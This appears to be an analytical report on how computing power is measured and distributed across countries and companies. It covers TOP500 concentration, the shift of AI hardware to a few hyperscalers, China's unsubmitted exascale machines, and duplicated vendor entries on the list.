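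A country's share of listed computing power is very weak evidence about the country if one operator's withdrawal cuts it from 12% to under 1%. Anyone using such figures for policy should at least publish the share both with and without that operator.

### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. The index is 1 if one firm has the whole market and 0.1 if ten firms have a tenth each. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

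The index works for countries too. A country's share of systems is its number of machines divided by 500, so the sums for two lists are:

**November 2019: (228² + 117² + 29² + ...) ÷ 500² = 67,836 ÷ 250,000 = 0.27**

**November 2026: (163² + 47² + 46² + ...) ÷ 500² = 33,736 ÷ 250,000 = 0.13**

China, the United States and Japan had the largest shares of the list in 2019, and the United States, Germany and Japan had the largest in 2026. The concentration index halved between those years. The 2019 list was about as concentrated as one divided equally among 3.7 countries, and the 2026 list was about as concentrated as one divided equally among 7.4. The number of countries and territories with at least one listed machine rose from 28 to 47.

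The index halved mostly because of a change in who reports, so the drop is weak evidence of wider access to computing power. China's 228 machines contributed more than three quarters of the 2019 index, so it was bound to drop sharply once they left the list, whether or not they were still running. The spread to 47 countries, however, is probably real.

The index falls less when it is calculated from shares of performance. The American and Chinese shares alone make the 2019 index at least 0.24 (0.378² + 0.319²). For 2026, the United States, China and Japan together contribute 0.16. Every other country has a smaller share than Japan's 8.1%, which limits how much they can add, so the full index is between 0.16 and 0.20.

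Including LineShine, the largest machine in the world, makes the list look less concentrated because the machine is outside the United States, which already had the largest share. Without LineShine, the American share rises to 42.6% and the index to at least 0.19.

The result also depends on what counts as one country. The European Union's members had 137 machines between them in November 2026. Treating the EU as a single owner would raise the index, measured by number of systems, from 0.13 to 0.20. That might be reasonable for machines the EU helped pay for, such as JUPITER in Germany and LUMI in Finland, but not for Eni's computers, which don't belong to the EU in any useful sense.

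### The 27 new systems of November 2026

Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list (5.4%) were new, a record low, and the top ten machines all kept their places, according to TOP500. New entries were already scarce a year earlier, when The Next Platform (2025) found the list the weakest for new machines since June 2024.

Total performance grew by 4.4% in the six months to November, from 18.74 to 19.57 exaflops. It had grown by 25% in the previous six months, though LineShine supplied more than half of that increase. The largest newcomer in November was HANGANG, a South Korean machine that entered in twelfth place. Its 342.6 petaflops equalled about 41% of the growth.

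Speeds kept rising further down the list. ServerNews reported that the slowest machine now runs at 2.857 petaflops, 7.3% faster than the slowest in June, and that a place in the top 50 requires 12% more speed than before.

At least 14 of the 27 machines that dropped off the list to make room for new ones were Chinese. China's total fell from 31 to 18, a net loss of 13, even though it added at least one machine, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese-designed processors and AI chips.

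Commentators have offered several explanations. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, blamed AI data centers, which were taking up new hardware while traditional supercomputers had to wait. The Russian trade publication Открытые системы reported in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) that the TOP500's organisers also pointed to a shift towards AI "factories", and to operators moving from record-setting machines to systems that serve many users and tasks at once. ServerNews suggested that the supercomputer market had matured, with stable leaders and few newcomers.

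The AI explanation seems the most plausible, but it could mean two things. AI companies may be buying chips that laboratories would otherwise have put into supercomputers, leaving fewer traditional machines. Or the number of large machines may be growing as fast as ever, but their owners see no reason to run Linpack on them. *Green HPC* (2024), a study of the list's energy data, had already found the list less complete than in its early years because most of the largest cloud companies' systems were missing. The TOP500 doesn't show whether a machine is missing because it was never built or because nobody submitted it. A mature market is a less plausible explanation because companies are building AI data centers so quickly, unless it means only the market for scientific machines.

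With turnover this low, a country's share would increasingly reflect what its laboratories and companies bought several years earlier. Until 2012, about 190 systems changed in each edition, so enough new ones arrived in 16 months to fill the whole list. At 27 per edition, that would take more than nine years.

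## How computing power moved from public laboratories to a few companies

In 2019 governments and universities owned most of the largest known computers for AI. By 2025 companies owned most of them, and five American companies had more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The TOP500's country shares don't reflect this change, because they combine the computers of government laboratories and cloud companies in the same country.

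### Makers, builders, owners and users

One company may design a supercomputer's chips, another may build the machine and another may own it, while the people who use it work somewhere else again. These are four machines from TOP500's June 2026 list:

| Machine | AI chips | Builder | Owner | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | AMD | HPE | Department of Energy | Government weapons scientists |
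| HPC7, Italy | AMD | HPE | Eni | Eni |
| KDDI GPU Cloud, Japan | Nvidia | HPE | KDDI | Cloud customers |
| Eagle, United States | Nvidia | Microsoft | Microsoft | Cloud customers |

HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) is an American computer maker, and KDDI is a Japanese telecoms company. The kind of control an organization has over computing power depends on its role. A chip designer can refuse to sell, an owner can cut off a customer, and the user decides what to train.

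It isn't always clear which company to credit as a machine's manufacturer. TOP500's table lists Intel as the manufacturer of Aurora, the fourth-ranked machine, but TOP500's announcement of the same list credits HPE, as does HPE (2026). Either answer is reasonable because Aurora is an HPE Cray system with Intel chips. HPE's machines in the top ten account for 30% of the whole list's performance if Aurora is included and 25% if it isn't.

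### Builders and chip designers on the TOP500

Cray Research made 63% of the supercomputers in Hans Meuer's 1986 count. IBM later built five of the machines that led the TOP500. The last of these was Summit, which still ranked first in November 2019. Summit and three other IBM machines that CDRinfo described that year, Sierra, Lassen and AiMOS, combined IBM processors with Nvidia V100 chips, which supplied much of their speed.

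HPE bought Cray in 2019 and still uses the name. According to HPE (2025), its machines held first place for eight editions in a row. LineShine ended the run in June 2026. Tarre (2026), in *HPE takes six of top 10 spots in supercomputer ranking*, credits HPE's machines with more than 11.4 exaflops but doesn't specify the measure. It is probably theoretical speed, because if it were Rmax, HPE would have 61% of the list's total capacity and would have to have built nearly two thirds of the capacity below the top ten.

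The Chinese company Lenovo leads by number of machines. It built 162 of the 500 on the November 2024 list, according to Command Linux's *Linux In TOP 500 Supercomputers Statistics 2026*, but none of the top ten in June 2026. HPE says it has the largest share of total performance. In 2019, whether China or the United States led also depended on whether one counted machines or added up their speed.

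Chip shares depend even more on what one counts. In June 2026 Intel supplied the central processors in 53.2% of listed machines and AMD those in 38.4%. AMD's share passed 40% in November, up from 35.6% a year earlier, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). But in the fastest machines, accelerators do most of the arithmetic. These are chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that work alongside the central processor. Only about half of the machines on the November 2025 list had accelerators, and The Next Platform calculated that they supplied 86.2% of the list's theoretical performance.

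Machines with Nvidia accelerators had 51.3% of that accelerated performance, machines with AMD accelerators had 37.8%, and machines with Intel accelerators had 10.9%. Aurora accounts for nearly all of Intel's share, and El Capitan and Frontier account for about two thirds of AMD's. All three machines belong to the US Department of Energy. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the two companies were level by June 2026. AMD is far behind Nvidia in the wider AI market. In the public estimates of AI chip production up to 2025 that Pilz and colleagues collected, AMD's MI300 series made up only 3–4% of the total.

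Nvidia says it "powers" more than 400 of the 500 listed machines, but that count can't be used to measure who has AI chips. Only 276 machines had any accelerator in June 2026, and 32 of those used AMD's, so more than 150 of the machines Nvidia counts must contain some other Nvidia product instead, usually networking equipment.

Companies have also come to own some of the machines near the top of the list. Public institutions owned all ten of the fastest machines in November 2019. In June 2026 Eni owned two of the top ten and Microsoft owned one, and these three machines had 16% of the top ten's combined performance. TOP500 (2026) records an "area of installation" for every machine, such as "Industry" for HPC7. The "Industry" category is too broad to be of much use for studying AI, since it can cover an oil company's simulations, a bank's servers and a cluster for training language models.

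### A survey of 500 AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset because the TOP500 lists few of the companies' AI machines. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. They then used the language model GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 possible machines, which they checked by hand.

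The researchers added machines from the TOP500 and Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, and two analysts searched in Chinese. The researchers kept their method for finding Chinese machines private. Some Chinese websites had removed information or begun to carry malware after earlier public reports cited them.

The full dataset has 825 entries. The researchers dropped those that were too small, possibly duplicates, not clearly on one site, doubtful or only planned. That left 470 machines, of which 389 started operating in 2019 or later. The shares by owner and country come from the 470, while the growth rates come from just 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started.

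These machines led the dataset at different times:

| Date | Machine | Owner | 16-bit speed (exaflops) | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.46 | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese public institution | 5.95 | 108,000 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 14.4 | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
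| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24.3 | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 198 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

The speed of the leading AI machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally, at a factor of 1.6 each. Pilz and colleagues cite a growth factor of 1.45 a year for the TOP500's first-placed machine between 1994 and 2023. That looks too low, because the 37-million-fold rise from the first list's CM-5 to LineShine, 33 years later, works out at a factor of 1.7 a year. Even compared with this higher rate, the speed of AI machines has grown much faster.

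Colossus was far above even this trend, with eight times the speed of the machine that had led nine months before. It probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the closely related H200. The power figure is an estimate built up from the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, other equipment in the servers and network roughly doubles that, and cooling and power conversion add about 10%:

**200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 million watts**

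That is about what 250,000 American households use. The cost is less certain, and Pilz and colleagues think such estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

xAI has no HPL result for Colossus on the TOP500, but Eagle's score gives some idea of what it might have been. At Eagle's 39 teraflops per chip, 200,000 chips would reach 7.8 exaflops, three and a half times LineShine's winning score. The real result might be lower, because it is harder to keep so many chips working on one problem.

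### The private share

Companies owned less than 40% of the dataset's computing capacity in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belonged to mixed projects, including private ones that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

The fastest public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year during this time, compared with 2.7 for the fastest company machines. El Capitan, the largest public machine in the dataset, had 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed. Its hardware cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus.

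Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to the commercial success of AI. Summit was a government-funded machine built for science. Once products based on large models began to attract customers, companies had a reason to spend billions on hardware. They also needed many machines to train models and answer users' questions, whereas a government usually builds a few for research.

The shift to private ownership has made it harder for academics to work on the largest models. They can rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, is often too expensive. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Governments also have less insight into the technology because they no longer own the most advanced machines.

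### Gaps in the survey

The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the capacity that meets its definition, and does so very unevenly. It includes between a fifth and a little over a third of Nvidia's H100s and H200s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers. It has 43% of the H100s Meta reportedly owned and none of Apple's. For about half of the 25 largest known training runs, it includes a machine that the developer used or could plausibly have used.

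The true private share is probably above 80%, because governments usually announce their machines and most of the missing chips belong to companies such as Google, Amazon and ByteDance.

The estimates of each country's share are less certain. The United States had about 75% of the capacity in March 2025 and China about 15%. Colossus alone was slightly faster than all the Chinese machines in the dataset combined. Without it, the American share would fall to about 70% and the Chinese share would rise to 19%. China's share appeared to reach 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether this was real or the result of machines missing from the dataset.

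Another drawback of counting sites is that a company may train one model across several of them. Google and OpenAI have reportedly done this, and Pilz and colleagues expect it to become more common as it gets harder to find enough electricity in one place. A company's total capacity may then be a better guide to what it can train than its largest machine.

### Five companies with 71% of the chips

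Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses recent years' sales of AI chips to estimate how much computing capacity each company owns, including capacity in unannounced machines. It estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The hardest part is dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, but it hasn't given each one's share. Epoch AI estimates the shares using financial analysts' estimates, then checks them against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, the share of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia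 would have fallen while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the figure to about 13%.

The hyperscalers' share of all AI chips is larger than their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of that coming from TPUs. By a crude conversion, the whole June 2026 TOP500 list equals about 480,000 H100s, around a tenth of Google's capacity.

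These figures depend on a lot of judgement. Analysts' estimates for Oracle are scarce, and those for AMD's customers date mostly from 2024. Chip sellers also record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a server maker, so a chip may count as owned for months before it is used. The five companies' combined share is still fairly well supported, because Nvidia's own statements limit how far off it can be, but each company's individual share is less certain.

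### Who uses the chips

The companies that develop the best-known models own surprisingly little of this hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
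|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The best evidence is for OpenAI, which published that its data centers had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from these figures by assuming a mix of Nvidia models. Its estimate implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.5 for Colossus. The lower figure is plausible because OpenAI had many newer and more efficient chips.

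Google DeepMind's range is much wider. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and the rest serves both DeepMind and products such as search and advertising. Outsiders don't know how Google divides that remainder, so DeepMind could have had more capacity than OpenAI or barely more than half as much.

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Customers had bought about 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but not all were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use and the five developers had 38%. If it takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51%. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers and to systems that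 choose which posts and advertisements people see.

A machine's user can also change while its owner stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data center xAI had built to train its own models, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. In its ownership data, Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them, so the deal does not change the listed owner, but anyone estimating what Anthropic could train would need to know about it.

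### China's share: 15% or 5%

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, a third of the share Pilz and colleagues found for China in March of that year. But Epoch AI's 5% represents far more hardware, about a million H100-equivalents, compared with 110,000 for the Chinese machines in Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

Part of the gap comes from the difference in units. The 15% figure is based on 16-bit speeds, while both groups calculate H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds. An H100 is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so a chip without an 8-bit mode counts for half as much in H100-equivalents as it would in a 16-bit comparison. The dataset contains 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union, so China's share by this measure is at most 11%.

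How each group finds chips probably explains most of the remaining difference. Pilz and colleagues can count only machines that someone has published information about, so they miss nearly all of Google's TPUs. Epoch AI starts from sales and includes the TPUs, which raises the American total and lowers China's share. Pilz and colleagues also miss many chips in China, including nearly all of those Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

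They believe their dataset covers both countries about equally well, but one of their checks suggests otherwise. The dataset contained 20% of China's total 16-bit capacity at the end of 2024, as estimated by the market research firm IDC, but only around 10% of all AI chips produced worldwide. If Chinese machines were twice as likely to be in the dataset, the 11% should be closer to 5.5%. That nearly matches Epoch AI's figure, although the two coverage estimates use different units and the match may be partly luck.

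The nine months between the two estimates also matter because the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled during 2025, while official sales of Nvidia chips to China paused after the United States tightened its export rules. Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen over time.

Pilz and colleagues count machines located in China, while Epoch AI counts chips sold to companies based in China, even if the chips are used elsewhere. This probably makes little difference for China, because most chips that Chinese companies own are likely to be in the country. It matters more for places where American companies build data centers. A Microsoft data center in Norway adds to Norway's share when computing power is counted by location, and to Microsoft's share when it is counted by ownership.

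Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Counting those chips would add about half a percentage point to China's share, and even half a million would raise it only to between 7% and 8%. Rented capacity could matter more for what Chinese developers can train, but neither dataset measures it.

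Companies own most AI computing capacity by either method. They had about 80% of the capacity that Pilz and colleagues found, and just five companies have 71% of the capacity in Epoch AI's data. The United States also leads China by a wide margin with both methods. Pilz and colleagues found that it had about five times China's capacity in 16-bit speed and almost eight times in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned more than four times as much capacity as all Chinese companies combined. China's exact share is much less certain, and a policy that would make sense if that share were 5% but not if it were 15% needs better evidence than either source provides.

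Government laboratories now have very little of the total AI computing power. At 16-bit precision, El Capitan is as fast as about 44,000 H100s, or roughly 0.2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

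## Machines the list misses and entries that mislead

Some of the world's largest machines are missing from the TOP500 because their owners never submitted a result. Manufacturers have also filled hundreds of places on the list with ordinary company servers, and in one case entered a single cluster as 19 separate systems.

### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

China probably had the first two machines to exceed one exaflop on HPL, and neither has appeared on the TOP500. One is OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi. The other is Tianhe-3, from the National University of Defense Technology, which also built Tianhe-2.

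The most specific account of how fast OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are comes from one anonymous source. In *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* (2021), the trade publication The Next Platform cited a person in the United States who said engineers had run HPL on both machines in March 2021. OceanLight reportedly reached 1.05 exaflops out of a theoretical 1.3 and drew 35 megawatts, and Tianhe-3 performed almost identically.

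Published research supports the figure of 1.05 exaflops for OceanLight. Chinese scientists used about 42 million of its cores to simulate a quantum computer, which won them the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in scientific computing. At 1.05 exaflops, each OceanLight core would be 2.9 times as fast as one of TaihuLight's 10.6 million cores, which is plausible for a machine about five years newer. OceanLight would also have reached 81% of its theoretical peak speed, about the same as LineShine.

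The evidence for Tianhe-3 is weaker. Its designers published papers about a chip called the MT-3000 and a 1,024-chip prototype with a theoretical speed of nearly 12 petaflops. The Next Platform later reported rumours of higher HPL speeds, 1.22 exaflops for OceanLight and 1.57 for Tianhe-3. It calculated that Tianhe-3 would need about 160,000 MT-3000s, but it based that number on the rumoured speed, so the calculation doesn't confirm the rumour.

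The 1.57 exaflops figure may not refer to Tianhe-3. The Next Platform assumed that Tianhe-3 was the same machine as Xingyi, which China unveiled in Guangzhou in December 2023. But Chinese state media had placed Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. Press reports also described Xingyi as only twice as fast as Tianhe-2A, or about 200 petaflops.

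A third set of figures comes from Jack Dongarra, who told the South China Morning Post that China might already have three exascale machines (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* quotes him as putting their speeds at 1.3 to 1.7 exaflops, and mentions a further machine of 2 exaflops. If these are theoretical speeds, the low end of his range matches the anonymous source's figure for OceanLight.

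China's own annual ranking also leaves out the exascale machines. Its 2024 leader was an unnamed 620-petaflop system, according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025). The Chinese heading above that figure means "peak", so the HPL result was probably lower. Even so, the machine would have ranked around fifth on the TOP500, but it wasn't listed there.

OceanLight's HPL speed is probably between 1.05 and 1.22 exaflops. Tianhe-3 could have reached anywhere from about 1 to 1.6 exaflops, and there is a real chance that its full-sized version was much smaller than rumoured.

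### When China stopped submitting

Sources disagree about when Chinese submissions to the TOP500 ended. Jon Peddie Research gives 2019 (*China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*), and Reuters gives 2023 (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026). Tom's Hardware says China stopped entering its fastest systems around 2021 (*China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*).

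The number of new entries on each list settles most of this:

| List | New systems, all countries | Chinese systems | New Chinese systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 39 | 173 | probably 13 or more |
| November 2022 | 41 | 162 | very few |
| June 2023 | 44 | 134 | none or one |
| November 2024 | 54 | 63 | none |
| June 2026 | 43 | 31 | at least one (LineShine) |
| November 2026 | 27 | 18 | one |

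The number of new Chinese systems on the June 2022 list is an inference. China had 173 systems on both that list and the previous one, although 39 machines from all countries had dropped off. Because China had about a third of the list, at least 13 of those 39 were probably Chinese, and about as many new Chinese systems must have replaced them. In November 2022, ServeTheHome, a website that reviews server hardware, saw very few new Chinese systems. On the June 2023 list, TechSpot counted one and DIGITIMES counted none.

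So 2019 is wrong for the country as a whole, and the other two dates refer to different events. The operators of the exascale machines had HPL results in March 2021 but didn't submit them for the June list. New entries from ordinary Chinese systems continued until about mid-2022 and had almost stopped a year later. In June 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*) that research institutions' submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States.

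China's count then fell because its old machines became too slow for the list. The systems that dropped off in November 2026 had been on it for an average of 5.4 years, according to Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算*. Most had Intel processors from 2017 to 2019. Such a decline is evidence of when China stopped reporting, but almost no evidence of what it was building at the time.

### The June 2022 list with the missing machines

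*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* quotes Dongarra as saying that the missing Chinese machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys". A rough calculation for June 2022, when Frontier became the first exascale machine on the list, shows how much they alter it.

All 500 systems had a combined HPL speed of 4.4 exaflops. China's listed machines had about 0.5 exaflops in November 2019, and that total probably changed little before 2022, since China added no very large machine to the list. The table uses 2.0 exaflops for the United States, but this figure is less certain. The American total would have been about 1.7 exaflops if the country had gained only Frontier since 2019, and 2.35 if it had also kept its 2019 share of everything else.

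| Machines added | China | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% | 43% |
| OceanLight at 1.05 exaflops | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| OceanLight and Tianhe-3 at 1.05 each | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| OceanLight at 1.22, Tianhe-3 at 1.57 | 46% | 28% | 26% |

The third row, for example, comes from this sum:

**(0.5 + 1.05 + 1.05) ÷ (4.4 + 1.05 + 1.05) = 2.6 ÷ 6.5 = 40%**

Whether China or the United States had more scientific computing power in 2022 depends on Tianhe-3, for which the evidence is weaker than for OceanLight. Counting both machines would put China ahead even at the highest estimate for the United States, while counting only OceanLight, at 1.05 exaflops, would leave the United States ahead even at the lowest.

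### Company clusters, secret machines and Blue Waters

Companies' AI machines are a much larger gap in the list than China's two missing machines. In June 2023, six to eight of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers, with eight chips each, were enough for a place on the list, according to ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023). Nvidia had been selling out of H100s for months, yet only four new systems on the list used them. ServeTheHome concluded that the buyers didn't care about the TOP500.

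In November 2026, about 73 H100s as fast as those in Microsoft's Eagle would have been enough for a place on the list. The 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus could have made roughly 2,700 clusters of that size. In 2018, The Next Platform estimated that Google had about three million servers and could have filled the entire list with pieces of its data centers.

Microsoft is an exception among the largest cloud companies. In June 2023 it had seven clusters on the list with a combined HPL speed of 153 petaflops, and The Next Platform noted that the clusters ran scientific and engineering work for paying customers.

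Military and intelligence agencies have unlisted machines too. The Next Platform suggested in 2018 that these agencies might have as much scientific computing power as the whole list, but it gave no count, so this is little more than a guess. The US government does list some machines it uses for secret work, including El Capitan, which it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons.

Some operators have kept their machines off the list because they object to the test. In 2012, the University of Illinois declined to submit Blue Waters, a large American research machine. Its operators argued that an HPL score was a poor measure of the work scientists would do on it. Six years later, Jones (2018), in *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List*, still cited it as a well-known supercomputer missing from the list.

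HPCwire's *HPC Under the Covers* (2018) reported an example of the same objection from a speaker on a 2018 conference panel. TaihuLight was about five times as fast as Switzerland's Piz Daint in operations per second, but Piz Daint was two to three times as fast on a test from weather and climate research. Unlike the Illinois team, Piz Daint's operators did submit their machine to the list.

### Who filled the middle of the list

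The number of Chinese entries rose from 37 in June 2015 to 109 that November. Part of this was a recovery, since China had 76 entries in June 2014. Most of the new entries came from manufacturers. TOP500 credited Sugon with 49 systems worldwide and Lenovo with 25, up from three. Inspur had 15 and Huawei two, according to insideHPC's *China's HPC Vendors Look to US and European Markets* (2015).

Lenovo's rise was partly due to relabeling. It had bought IBM's standard server business the year before, and another 14 systems appeared under both companies' names.

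Many of the later entries were identical. A manufacturer would run HPL on one cluster and then submit the result once for every copy it had sold. Jones, a consultant whose analysis the TOP500 published on its own website, found 124 such copies among the 500 entries of June 2018:

| | Entries | Entries without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 500 | 376 |
| Lenovo | 117 | 61 |
| HPE | 79 | 62 |

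Without the copies, HPE would have been the largest manufacturer instead of Lenovo. Other companies submitted the remaining 51 copies. Jones didn't break the copies down by country, so it isn't clear how many of China's 206 entries on that list were copies.

Two of Lenovo's entries from June 2018, ranked 389th and 390th, look like typical copies. TOP500 lists both owners only as "Hosting Services". Each entry has 28,800 cores, an HPL speed of 0.82 petaflops and a problem size of 8,586,432 equations. At that speed, solving that many equations would take nearly six days and need about 590 terabytes of memory. A hosting company is unlikely to have given up a cluster for that long to run a benchmark, so the problem size is probably wrong in both entries.

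The owners of these clusters mostly used them for websites and other online services. The type of network helps indicate a machine's use, because processors in a scientific machine exchange data constantly and usually need a specialized fast network, while web servers can use ordinary Ethernet. ServeTheHome's *Top500 June 2018 Edition New Systems Analysis* (2018) found that 63 of Lenovo's 64 new systems used Ethernet. The Next Platform reported that only one of the list's 76 systems with the faster kinds of Ethernet did scientific computing. Its information came from Mellanox, which had supplied network adapters for all 76.

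Western manufacturers had done the same thing earlier. According to The Next Platform, IBM split up commercial clusters for the list in the 2000s, and IBM and HPE supplied most such machines before Lenovo, Sugon and Inspur took over. HPE was still doing it in 2023. The practice accounts for some of China's rise on the list between 2015 and 2019.

Splitting one cluster into several entries has also inflated the American total. In June 2023, 19 of the list's 44 new systems were pieces of a single cluster that Lenovo submitted, belonging to an unnamed software company in the United States. TOP500's *Frontier Remains Sole Exaflop Machine and Retains Top Spot* reports that the number of American entries rose from 126 to 150, while China's fell from 162 to 134. ServeTheHome thought two entries would have been reasonable, one for the cluster's AMD processors and one for its Intel processors. That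 would have left the United States with 133 entries, one fewer than China. The new American lead reported in the press was therefore partly a result of how Lenovo had divided one customer's computers.

Copies distort shares of performance much less than shares of entries. If each of the 124 copies in June 2018 had been about as fast as the two hosting clusters, together they would have made up a quarter of the entries but only 8% of the list's 1.22 exaflops.

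The editors have done little to stop these entries. TOP500's rules for 2026 don't prohibit copies or limit the number of systems from one customer. A hosting cluster also counts as a general-purpose machine that stays in service. The ban on systems assembled only for the list could arguably exclude part of a cluster, but the editors accepted all 19 of the software company's entries.

ServeTheHome thought the editors were in an awkward position, because removing the extra entries would have left 27 new systems in June 2023 and made the list look out of date. Three years later, far fewer such clusters arrived, and the number of new systems fell to 27 anyway. The number of industrial systems on the list fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 in November 2026, and Eastmoney classed only two of the latest new systems as industrial.

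### What operators gain and risk

Submitting a machine takes a public laboratory some engineers' time and a few hours of computing, and the publicity can help with its next budget. The speaker who compared TaihuLight with Piz Daint thought the list now mattered mainly for politics and funding. Dongarra has said that countries saw a place in the top ten as a trophy.

Manufacturers use the list as advertising. In 2017 Lenovo set a goal of becoming the largest supplier of TOP500 systems by 2020, and in June 2018 it announced that it had succeeded (Young, 2018, *Lenovo Data Center Group largest provider of TOP500 supercomputers*). Nearly half of Lenovo's entries on that month's list were copies.

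Chinese laboratories risked more by submitting results. In April 2021, a month after the reported exascale runs, the United States put several Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A high rank could have drawn attention to other suppliers. According to Asia Financial, Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that China had withheld its results because it feared tougher American measures. He has also said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit, which suggests that the decision was not theirs.

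The Next Platform offered a less flattering explanation. Frontier was due soon and expected to be faster, so leaking the results gave China credit for being first without giving the Americans an official score to beat. This could explain 2021, but it doesn't really explain why hundreds of smaller Chinese systems also stopped appearing on the list.

LineShine's entry in 2026 helps test these accounts. Its designers told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and so felt free to submit it, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. That would be surprising for a machine at a national supercomputing centre, and nobody outside China has confirmed it. But a ban covering only state-funded machines would explain why LineShine is on the list while OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing.

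The risk to suppliers seems to matter more than fear of the Entity List. That fear can't be the whole explanation, because the centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen have both been on the Entity List since 2021 and only Shenzhen submitted. LineShine's operators gave Dongarra detailed figures for its cores, memory and network but, according to his report, didn't name the processor's manufacturer or manufacturing process. They could therefore take credit for the machine without identifying the factory, which US officials would most want to find.

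One entry isn't a return to normal reporting, and only one more new Chinese system followed in November 2026.

Most hyperscalers have little to gain from an HPL score. Their customers care about speed on AI work, and a detailed entry could show competitors how many chips they have in one place. Microsoft has a better reason to take part because it sells computing time to engineers and scientists, who do look at the TOP500. The same goes for Japan's SoftBank and KDDI, which have also submitted AI machines.

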